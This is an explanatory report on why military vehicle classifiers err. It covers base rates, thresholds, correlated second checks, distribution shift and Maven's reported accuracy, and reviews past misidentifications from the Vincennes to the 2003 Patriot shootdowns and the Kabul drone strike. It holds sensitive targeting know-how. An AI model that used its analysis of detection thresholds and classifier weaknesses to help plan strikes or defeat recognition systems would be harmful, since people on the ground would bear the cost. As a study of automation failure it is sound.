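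The correction therefore works when the mix of traffic changes but the classifier's error rates for each kind of vehicle stay the same. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) says that poor results "should not be a surprise" when there is little evidence that a change is of this kind. An exodus may well change the error rates, since a car with mattresses on its roof looks different from the same car without them. Test results can also differ greatly from performance elsewhere. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a model that was right about a quarter of the time. To find the current rates, somebody has to check a sample of recent labels against ground truth.

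### Where to set the threshold

*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, shows why a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains the theory with two overlapping bell curves along a scale of evidence. One curve shows how much evidence the observer gets when there is a signal, and the other shows how much they get when there is only noise.

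The classifier scores each vehicle by how military it looks. Most civilian vehicles score low and most military ones score high, but some farm lorries score higher than some army trucks. The classifier flags every vehicle that scores above a threshold. No threshold eliminates both false alarms and misses, because the two groups' scores overlap.

The table shows the invented road on a normal day at four thresholds. The figures are based on two assumed bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the 90 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate used so far.

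| Threshold | Military vehicles caught (of 40) | Missed | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 2 | 196 | 16% |
| As in the example | 36 | 4 | 98 | 27% |
| High | 29 | 11 | 20 | 60% |
| Very high | 17 | 23 | 2 | 90% |

A supplier could honestly advertise the same model as catching 95 per cent of military vehicles or as being right in 90 per cent of its flags, but not both at once on this road. (The last row is the least certain, since it depends on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores are least likely to follow a neat bell shape.)

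*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the rule for setting the best threshold from the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the classifier should flag a vehicle on this road only when its appearance is at least 49 times as likely for a military vehicle as for a civilian one, because civilian vehicles are 49 times as common. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should flag a vehicle when its appearance is at least as likely for a military vehicle as for a civilian one. When civilian traffic triples, the 49 becomes 147, so a threshold that was right in the morning can be much too low by the evening.

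How bad each error is depends on what people will do with the flag. A low threshold makes sense if an analyst will check every flagged vehicle before anybody acts, since a false alarm then takes only a minute to review. It is much harder to defend if the symbols go straight to a platoon leader's handheld device. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats the threshold as a choice that a commander has to weigh with numbers. In one of its invented cases, a strict rule is right about 99 of every 100 people it selects but misses half of the real targets. Relaxing the rule identifies more of the targets but also selects more civilians.

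Real models can miss most objects or raise mostly false alarms. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested models that search a picture for whatever object the user names. On aerial images, one group of models was cautious. Between 36 and 93 per cent of its detections were right, but it found less than 4 per cent of the objects. Another model, OWLv2, found more but produced 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. No model did well on both measures. When the two curves overlap that much, moving the threshold only trades missed objects for false alarms. Reducing both requires moving the curves apart, for example with a sharper camera or better training data.

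### What a second look adds

Checking the flagged vehicles a second time can help far more than moving the threshold, but only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the second check has the same two rates as the classifier and its errors are independent of the classifier's. It confirms 90 per cent of the 36 correct flags, or about 32, and 5 per cent of the 98 false ones, or about 5. Of the 37 vehicles that pass both checks, 87 per cent are military. The second check also adds about four misses, because it wrongly rejects some military vehicles and cannot recover those the classifier missed.

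If the second check is the same model looking at the same frame of video, it flags the same 36 military vehicles and 98 civilian ones, and the predictive value stays at 27 per cent. The staff are worse off if they now describe the 134 vehicles as "confirmed". Many real checks are partly independent. If the second check repeats half of the false alarms and confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags, the predictive value is about 40 per cent.

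Two checks are independent here if civilian vehicles that the first mislabels as military are no more likely than other civilian vehicles to be mislabelled by the second. Even independent checks should agree more often than chance, because both are applied to the same vehicle. When the first check's mistakes do make the second's more likely, *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* calls this *conditional dependence*. Doctors have the same difficulty with repeated tests, and *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test where one exists.

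A second model from another supplier may make the same mistakes as the first. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that even image classifiers of different designs tended to fail on the same pictures. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 images of skin that every model tested got wrong, where chance would have produced about three at most. It suggests several possible causes, including shared training data and inherently ambiguous pictures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer. None of these studies looked at military vehicles, but a farm lorry that resembles an army truck from above is likely to do so for any model that uses overhead images.

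A human check can have the same weakness. Wolf distinguishes between reviewing the machine's own data to see whether the result looks right and applying a feature that the machine didn't use. An analyst who looks again at the canvas-covered truck in the same frame is reviewing the same data, while one who rewinds the video and sees the truck leave a farmyard, or learns from a radio intercept that an army column is on that road, is applying a new feature.

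Checking a target against several databases can also fail if they share a fault. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA director testified that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location.

The same risk arises when one model feeds several displays, as some of NGA's models do. A headquarters might see the truck on its own map and then hear of it from a neighbouring unit whose software runs the same model. Both reports come from a single observation of the truck, but the headquarters could mistake the second for confirmation by another source, which would justify the top credibility grade beside the symbol.

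## Why do vehicle classifiers make mistakes in war?

Vehicle classifiers make mistakes in war for two main reasons. Scenes in war differ from the pictures that engineers used to train the classifiers, and some pictures do not show whether a vehicle is in military or civilian use, because a soldier and a farmer can drive the same lorry.

### What a classifier learns

To build the road classifier, engineers collect pictures of vehicles, and people label each one "military" or "civilian". The model is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. It computes a score for each picture, and the training software compares the score with the label and adjusts every number slightly to bring the score closer to the label. After many passes through the collection, the scores mostly match the labels. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point,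 click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book.

Because nobody tells the model what makes a vehicle military, it picks up any pattern in the pixels that goes with the label, even if it has nothing to do with vehicles. If most army trucks in the collection stood on sand and most civilian lorries on tarmac, a model could do well by learning the colour of the ground. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. On the bridge road, such a model would miss army trucks on tarmac and flag a farmer who turned off onto a dirt track.

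*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It exposes shortcuts, but it also harms models that have learned sensible patterns, since those patterns may look different in a new place. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, reports that even large models trained on huge general datasets perform worse under such shifts, especially in niche fields such as the military. A shift can also affect a model's ability to find a vehicle differently from its ability to identify it. Jungle might keep the model from finding a truck at all, while mud on the truck's sides might only make it harder to identify.

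### New terrain and weather

Maven's models had a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Manson says in an interview with The Wire China that the objects were different too.

In Ukraine, the models failed to recognise tanks, tell intact tanks from those whose turrets had blown off, or recognise objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. They began to recover after the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv and had their suppliers retrain the models. But retraining needs images of the new war, which are scarcest in its opening days.

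van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tried to isolate the effect of weather. They took photographs of 18 types of military vehicle and covered a growing share of each with grey marks. Some marks were large blocks, like a wall or a row of tree trunks, and others were small flecks and streaks, like snow and rain. When the marks covered about 80 per cent of the picture, one model lost 21.6 percentage points of accuracy to vertical bars and 60.2 to rain. A truck behind bars still shows some parts intact, whereas rain breaks up every edge. (Grey flecks are a crude stand-in for real weather, which also changes the ground and the light.)

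Extra training on the 18 types helped almost only with clean photographs. Retraining the last layer of another model raised its accuracy on these from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. But the published robustness scores imply that its average accuracy across all levels of snow, from none to total cover, rose only from about 30 to about 32 per cent.

### Angle, distance and sensor

An army truck's wheels, cab and canvas are visible from the side, but from directly above the truck looks like a rectangle. A model trained only on side views has learned few features that would help it identify the truck from above.

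Some standard tests barely measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar vehicles or viewing angles. MSTAR is a well-known collection of radar images of military vehicles. In the version used by *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), the training images come from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and the test images from one at 15 degrees. Both sets show the same individual vehicles, so a high score is little evidence that a classifier would recognize a different tank from a steeper angle. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), which tests 30 models on drone images, groups its vehicle-recognition results by camera angle, from 30 degrees to straight down.

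Training a detector for one view can also make it worse at another. The *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* tested detectors on military footage after extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. After the extra training, one detector's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial footage but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground footage. The aerial footage came from France and the ground footage from Norway, so terrain may explain part of the difference.

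Classifiers make more mistakes on distant vehicles because those vehicles cover fewer pixels. In the same study, no detector scored above 10 on objects seen from the air that covered less than about 32 by 32 pixels. The score was strict and also penalised loosely fitting boxes. Some detectors lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which would hardly matter to a commander.

A truck eight metres long and two and a half metres wide covers about 16 by 5 pixels in a satellite image with half-metre pixels, but only about 3 by 1 in one with three-metre pixels. *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024) counted vehicles to within 3 per cent of the true total in half-metre images. In three-metre images it could not find parked vehicles, though it could tell moving cars from moving trucks by the coloured streaks that motion leaves.

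### The 2021 Air Force test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. An experimental target recogniser first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in sensor data taken at a slant. Engineers then switched to a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90 per cent of the time. Because the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, his account does not show which change caused the errors. He also gave no sample size.

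The gap between the program's 25 percent accuracy and its 90 percent confidence is a failure of calibration. Testers measure calibration by grouping a model's answers by confidence score and counting the correct ones in each group. In a well-calibrated model, about 90 of every 100 answers that score about 0.90 are right. If Simpson meant that the program's typical score was 0.90, only about 25 of every 100 were right. If Simpson instead meant that the program was confident in nine cases out of ten, at least 65 of every 100 answers were both confident and wrong.

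A classifier's scores usually have to add up to one across the categories it knows, with no share reserved for objects unlike anything in its training pictures. When the road classifier is shown a combine harvester for the first time, it still has to divide its whole score between military and civilian. The harvester can score 0.90 for military if it slightly resembles a tracked army vehicle and looks even less like a car.

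Raising the threshold gives poor protection against errors of this kind, because the wrong answers have high scores too. Adjusting for the base rate won't correct the scores either. That works when only the mix of traffic has changed, but here a score of 0.90 from overhead is not the same strength of evidence as a score of 0.90 from the side. The staff would need labelled examples from overhead to find out how strong it is. Simpson blamed the training data and thought the Air Force should keep pursuing the technology.

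### Few real pictures, many artificial ones

The US military cannot go out and film more Russian or Chinese missile launchers the way a driverless-car company can film more pedestrians, so its engineers often use *synthetic data*, pictures generated by software.

In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) measured how far artificial pictures can make up for a shortage of real ones. They trained the same detector on different mixtures of pictures of 15 military vehicle types, then tested it on 449 real photographs. The simulated pictures came from detailed 3D models of the vehicles.

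| Training pictures for each vehicle type | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 150 simulated | 26.6 |
| 8 real | 62.9 |
| 8 real and 150 simulated | 77.8 |
| 24 real | 83.1 |
| 24 real and 150 simulated | 87.9 |

Hofmeijer and colleagues found that eight real photographs were far more useful for training a detector than 150 simulated images, though adding simulated images to real photographs still helped. They suggest that a detector trained only on simulated images may learn shortcuts from flaws in those images, and that a few real photographs correct those shortcuts, but they treat this as an open question. They also cite several studies in which making simulated images more varied helped more than making them more realistic.

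Image generators have a similar limit. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a comparison in which classifiers trained on real pictures chosen from a generator's training data consistently did better than classifiers trained on the generator's output.

The scores in the table are probably higher than a drone crew would get. Fokkinga and colleagues got all their real photographs from the web, and most were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to find. Engineers can also vary the training pictures only in ways they think of.

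### Labels that record a guess

Poor labels limit a model's accuracy, and Maven's early labels were poor. Manson told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled images inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on them when they got fed up. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

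Spending more on labelling can reduce careless mistakes more easily than it can resolve uncertainty about what a vehicle is used for. Two careful labellers will usually agree that a picture shows a tank, but a labeller looking at a pickup may know only that it left a house where analysts suspected fighters were living. If the pickup is labelled "military" for that reason, the classifier learns to associate the label with the pickup's shape and colour. It will then give similar-looking pickups higher scores, wherever they came from.

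A test cannot reveal analysts' labelling errors if it uses labels with the same errors. If analysts wrongly labelled one civilian pickup in five "military", a model that copied them perfectly would score 100 per cent on their test. In use, it would misidentify 20 per cent of civilian pickups as military.

### Camouflage and decoys

An opponent can create distribution shift on purpose. Camouflage causes misses by hiding the patterns a model has learned, and decoys cause false alarms by imitating them. CSET also lists deception among what can skew military data, so deception can affect the pictures engineers use to train the next model.

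Even people who sell these systems acknowledge that camouflage limits them. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, as saying that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Much of the war in Ukraine is not fought under those conditions.

### Maven's published accuracy

The public figures for Maven come mostly from journalists, and they measure different things. In Somalia, the first models assessed each video frame separately, so their boxes flickered on and off, and they picked up "everything", as Manson told Hendrix. They labeled clouds as flying school buses. Kraus writes that the special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, though more than half of its detections were wrong.

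Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* had already given a much higher figure, repeating a Defense One report that the algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate a week after combat trials began. Both figures could be true, because a model can correctly identify 80 per cent of the people, vehicles and buildings in its test and still draw most of its boxes around rocks and trees, which are far more common. But the operators disconnected the algorithm, which suggests that the lower figure was closer to their experience.

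*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, states that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The Kyiv Independent, also citing Bloomberg, gives the same figures for recognising tanks and adds that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Neither summary gives the number of images or the rate of false alarms.

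False alarms matter a great deal when software searches large areas. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, searching an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 incorrect detections.

The software's main advantage over people is speed. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a US drone strike. When the Maven team later ran the software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This is one favourable example, but it shows why a tool that recognises less than a person can still be useful. Manson says the team struggled to compare the software with people, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy and partly because people could never search as much ground.

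All these figures are out of date, and no current ones are public. NGA describes Maven's accuracy as "high" without giving a number. An official quoted by The Cipher Brief measured the year's progress by speed, saying delays had improved by 80 per cent. MeriTalk reports that the agency has introduced formal evaluation criteria, with a standard summary sheet for each model, and has accredited two models. The US began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, but Manson says accuracy on them is still "not where anyone would want it to be".

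### What newer models can do

Public research shows that models have become much better at recognising military vehicles in clear photographs. Much of the improvement comes from *vision-language models*, which learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures. These models can choose the best description for a new picture without being trained on that task.

Van Woerden and colleagues tested models on 18 vehicle types. The best of the original models of this kind, called CLIP, was right 34.8 per cent of the time. In a newer family, Perception Encoder, the largest model reached 88.5 per cent and the smallest reached 70.5 per cent. None of these models had special training on military vehicles. The larger models also handled artificial snow and rain better.

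A classifier that does well on clear photographs can do much worse on combat video. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested the mid-sized Perception Encoder model, which had scored 81 per cent on the clear photographs, on 289 vehicles cut from three videos from Ukraine. The model was right 81 per cent of the time on the first video, 45 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third, which the researchers attributed to differences in video quality. The task was easier in one respect, since the model only had to name a vehicle's function, such as "military truck", and not its exact type. The videos were public, so the model may have seen some of the images in training. The researchers labelled the vehicles by eye from the same frames, so the percentages measure how often the model agreed with them.

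Vision-language models have had more trouble with views from overhead. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) tested two models from 2023, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2, on two sets of aerial photographs. When they indicated that a picture contained a car, they were right between 7 and 39 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the set. Newer models may well do better, but the detectors tested in the *Comparative Study* still had weak results on small objects in 2026.

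### When the picture does not contain the answer

Better models will keep reducing recognition errors, such as mistaking a combine harvester for a tank, but they cannot determine what a vehicle is being used for if nothing in the picture shows it.

Pickups are among the hardest vehicles to classify because fighters and farmers drive the same models. Some fighters' pickups can be recognised by a gun mounted on the back, but not those with only a rifle on the back seat. Lorries can be just as difficult. The 15 military types in the study by Fokkinga and colleagues include trucks by DAF and Scania, which also sell lorries to haulage firms. An army truck usually has its own paint and fittings, but a lorry recently taken from a haulier may look unchanged. Neither that study nor the one by van Woerden and colleagues included pickups, so their high scores do not measure how well classifiers recognise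 them.

If one in every 50 white pickups on the bridge road carries fighters and all 50 look the same from above, a classifier has to give them all the same score, because it computes the score from the pixels. The best calibrated score is 0.02, the share that carry fighters. If the threshold is below 0.02, the classifier flags all 50 and is wrong about 49 of them. If the threshold is above 0.02, it misses the one carrying fighters. More training pictures would not help, because the pixels don't contain the information needed to tell the pickups apart. A classifier that could name the make and model of every pickup, a task in *RSLiveBench-UAV*, would have the same problem.

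Other sources can add information that a single picture lacks. Longer video may show men loading crates, or a radio intercept may place a unit on that road. But CSET points out that human behaviour can only be observed indirectly, and the men loading crates could be shopkeepers. The van at Barisha raised the same difficulty.

A label can also become wrong within hours if the vehicle's use changes. For example, a lorry may carry shells in the morning and flour in the afternoon. The label "military" combines what the camera shows with a guess about the driver, and a commander who sees only the symbol cannot separate the two. A label such as "pickup, no weapon visible" avoids this problem by describing only what the camera can show.

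## What do earlier cases of mistaken identity show?

Armed forces attacked the wrong vehicles and aircraft long before they had machine-learned classifiers, and investigators have reconstructed some of those mistakes almost second by second. In some cases the crew believed something that their instruments correctly contradicted, and in others they trusted instruments that were wrong. In two cases from Afghanistan, people misread video.

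### A climbing airliner that the crew thought was diving

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. About seven minutes after the radar detected the airliner, Captain Rogers fired two missiles at it. All 290 people on board died.

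The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, and that its transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code, gave only a civilian code. But key members of the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

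The belief that the airliner was a fighter probably began with a real signal from a different aircraft. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the zone in which the supervisor's equipment picked up transponder replies stayed over the airport until someone moved it by hand. Investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The supervisor saw a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14, but Aegis never recorded that code for the airliner.

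Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and senior officers shared. Those screens could not show altitude in real time, so the aircraft's climb, some of the best evidence against the tag, appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles.

As the aircraft came closer, the crew's idea of its altitude became less accurate. Each recollection in this table comes from a different person.

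| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

Faulty memory explains some of this. Fogarty concluded that one operator who remembered 7,800 feet was recalling the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. But faulty memory cannot explain why, in the last half-minute or so before the decision to fire, the sailor who coordinated the air picture reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending.

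Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also allowed that the sailor might simply have read out distances that listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two himself. The airliner was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could have been its distance in miles but sounded like a falling altitude in thousands of feet.

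The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking them. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the readout in front of the adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable. He trusted them over the machine, which is a different failure from automation bias.

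The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar emissions to support the identification, which suggests that evidence could still change his mind. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer system alone.

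By then, though, almost anything the aircraft did was consistent with an attack. It was in a civilian air corridor, but an attacker could hide in one. It transmitted a civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes too. The ship detected no radar signal from it, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. It didn't answer warnings, though the airline pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency, and some of the warnings addressed an "Iranian F-14". Each of these points is reasonable on its own, but together they left the pilot with very few ways to look harmless. A headquarters that has read "military" beside the canvas-covered truck can explain away hay bales as camouflage in much the same way.

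Not everyone thought the aircraft was hostile. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate Sides judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, and two of that ship's operators recalled identifying it as a regular passenger flight. The captain of the Sides had an easier decision because his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

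### Two aircraft lost to Patriot missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using Patriot, a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft, one over Kuwait and one over Iraq. In both cases, the information on the screens was wrong from the start.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

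*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) lists eight contributory factors found by the British inquiry. The Patriot computer's classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. Unknown to the crew, the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had no access to the wider air picture.

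The transponder query added little as a second check, because the lack of a reply was already one of the characteristics that the computer used to recognise a hostile missile. The crew were looking again at evidence that had helped to produce the symbol, and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also fail to reply.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a narrower explanation from US Central Command, which attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. That may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why one failed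 transponder was enough to cause two deaths.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The fullest public explanation is in *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who studied both shootdowns. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

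Then radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The standby rule was supposed to be a safeguard, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker and found White's aircraft instead of a missile.

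The official summary describes the error differently. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to military investigators, two Patriot batteries misidentified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated launch procedures. The summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military took more than 20 months to release the summary.

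If Hawley is right, the system detected an object where there was none and the aircraft was merely nearby, so nobody mistook the aircraft for a missile. His account is more detailed and explains more, but he wrote it years later and disagreed with the Army board, which wanted to reprimand the tactical director. The two versions call for different remedies, because better recognition of friendly aircraft would not stop the system from detecting missiles that don't exist. Agreement between two batteries would also prove little if the same interference had affected both.

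The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, which the board put at about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. That ratio doesn't count radar tracks, and with some 60 batteries watching, the board estimated that there could have been millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft, so a mistake that affected only about one flight in 20,000 accounted for nearly a fifth of the engagements.

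### Hawley's argument about supervision

Patriot crews were supposed to supervise the system, but Hawley argues that "an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew" is in practice a fully automated one.

To stop a wrong launch, an operator has to notice that something is odd, work out what is really there, and intervene in time. Noticing takes sustained attention, which people are bad at when nothing happens for hours. One general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Working out what is there requires knowing how the computer classifies tracks and where it tends to go wrong. But after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience, and the remaining training relied heavily on rote drills. An operator who can't tell a good classification from a bad one will approve both, so having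 an operator there doesn't change which launches happen.

A system can misidentify a target and a person can still approve the engagement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that this happened in some of the 2003 Patriot incidents, when the system was in semi-automatic mode. The operator's confirmation added little, and the same is true when an analyst clicks "accept" on every yellow box from a vehicle classifier.

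In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, and a technical specialist on the later investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened. But his evidence is a few incidents and long experience, without a comparison of well-trained and badly trained crews facing the same tracks. The British inquiry also described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. If Hawley is right about that crew, the Army's training standard was inadequate, and certifying that a crew had met it gave no assurance that the crew was well trained.

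It is less clear how much additional training would help. Hawley writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision, and that it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions, and taught operators to question its classifications, but it did not make training much longer. As of 2017, similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

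He does not conclude that people should do everything by hand, because operators who intervened too often could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

### Army Patriot and Navy Aegis

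Patriot and Aegis can both leave identification to people, identify tracks themselves, recommend targets, or fire unless somebody stops them. Kahn and colleagues compared how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual also warns them that the equipment for querying transponders may be faulty.

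On this account, the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on people, and both had disasters. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create or reduce automation bias, but that neither service's approach is fail-safe.

The comparison is useful, but the Vincennes fits it less neatly than they suggest. They write that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian. In his review in the US Department of Defense report, Crowe says that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It supplied a height, a speed and a code, and people had to infer the rest. The crew therefore gave the track a wrong label themselves and then failed to check it against correct measurements, rather than rejecting a correct label from the machine.

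The Navy manual dates from 1991, so it isn't evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier. Under the manual, crews must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come. A similar inference led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

The two services also had different jobs. Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for discussion. A handful of accidents is not enough to show which service's practice is safer, and the Navy's practice has not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many contributing problems, some systemic.

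### Misreading vehicles without a classifier

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, the crew of a US Predator drone began following three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A US special forces team was operating several miles away, and the crew had been told to expect a Taliban attack on it. The video showed two SUVs and a pickup carrying about 30 people. When some of the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban.

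Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported seeing children. The drone crew in Nevada doubted this, and later messages described the children as adolescents. The convoy then turned away from the special forces team, but the assessment did not change. After more than three hours of surveillance, US helicopters attacked the vehicles. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military's investigation, found that the strike had killed as many as 23 civilians and blamed the drone crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting.

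The camera had recorded vehicles, passengers and a change of direction. The crew believed the passengers were fighters because that was what they expected to see. The report of children could have corrected this belief, but it grew weaker as people passed it on. The doubt attached to a classifier's score can be lost in the same way before the score reaches a briefing.

In Kabul on 29 August 2021, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they believed Islamic State would use in an attack. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Drones followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He made several stops and loaded containers of water, and the people watching mistook the containers for explosives. A US missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of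 his family, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found confirmation bias, mistakes in carrying it out, and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but he said a viewer who didn't know to look could easily miss the child. As at Barisha, officials first cited a secondary explosion as evidence of explosives in the vehicle. Investigators later thought a propane tank was a more likely cause.

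Here too, a correct "civilian" label from a vehicle classifier would hardly have reassured people looking for a bomb in a civilian car.

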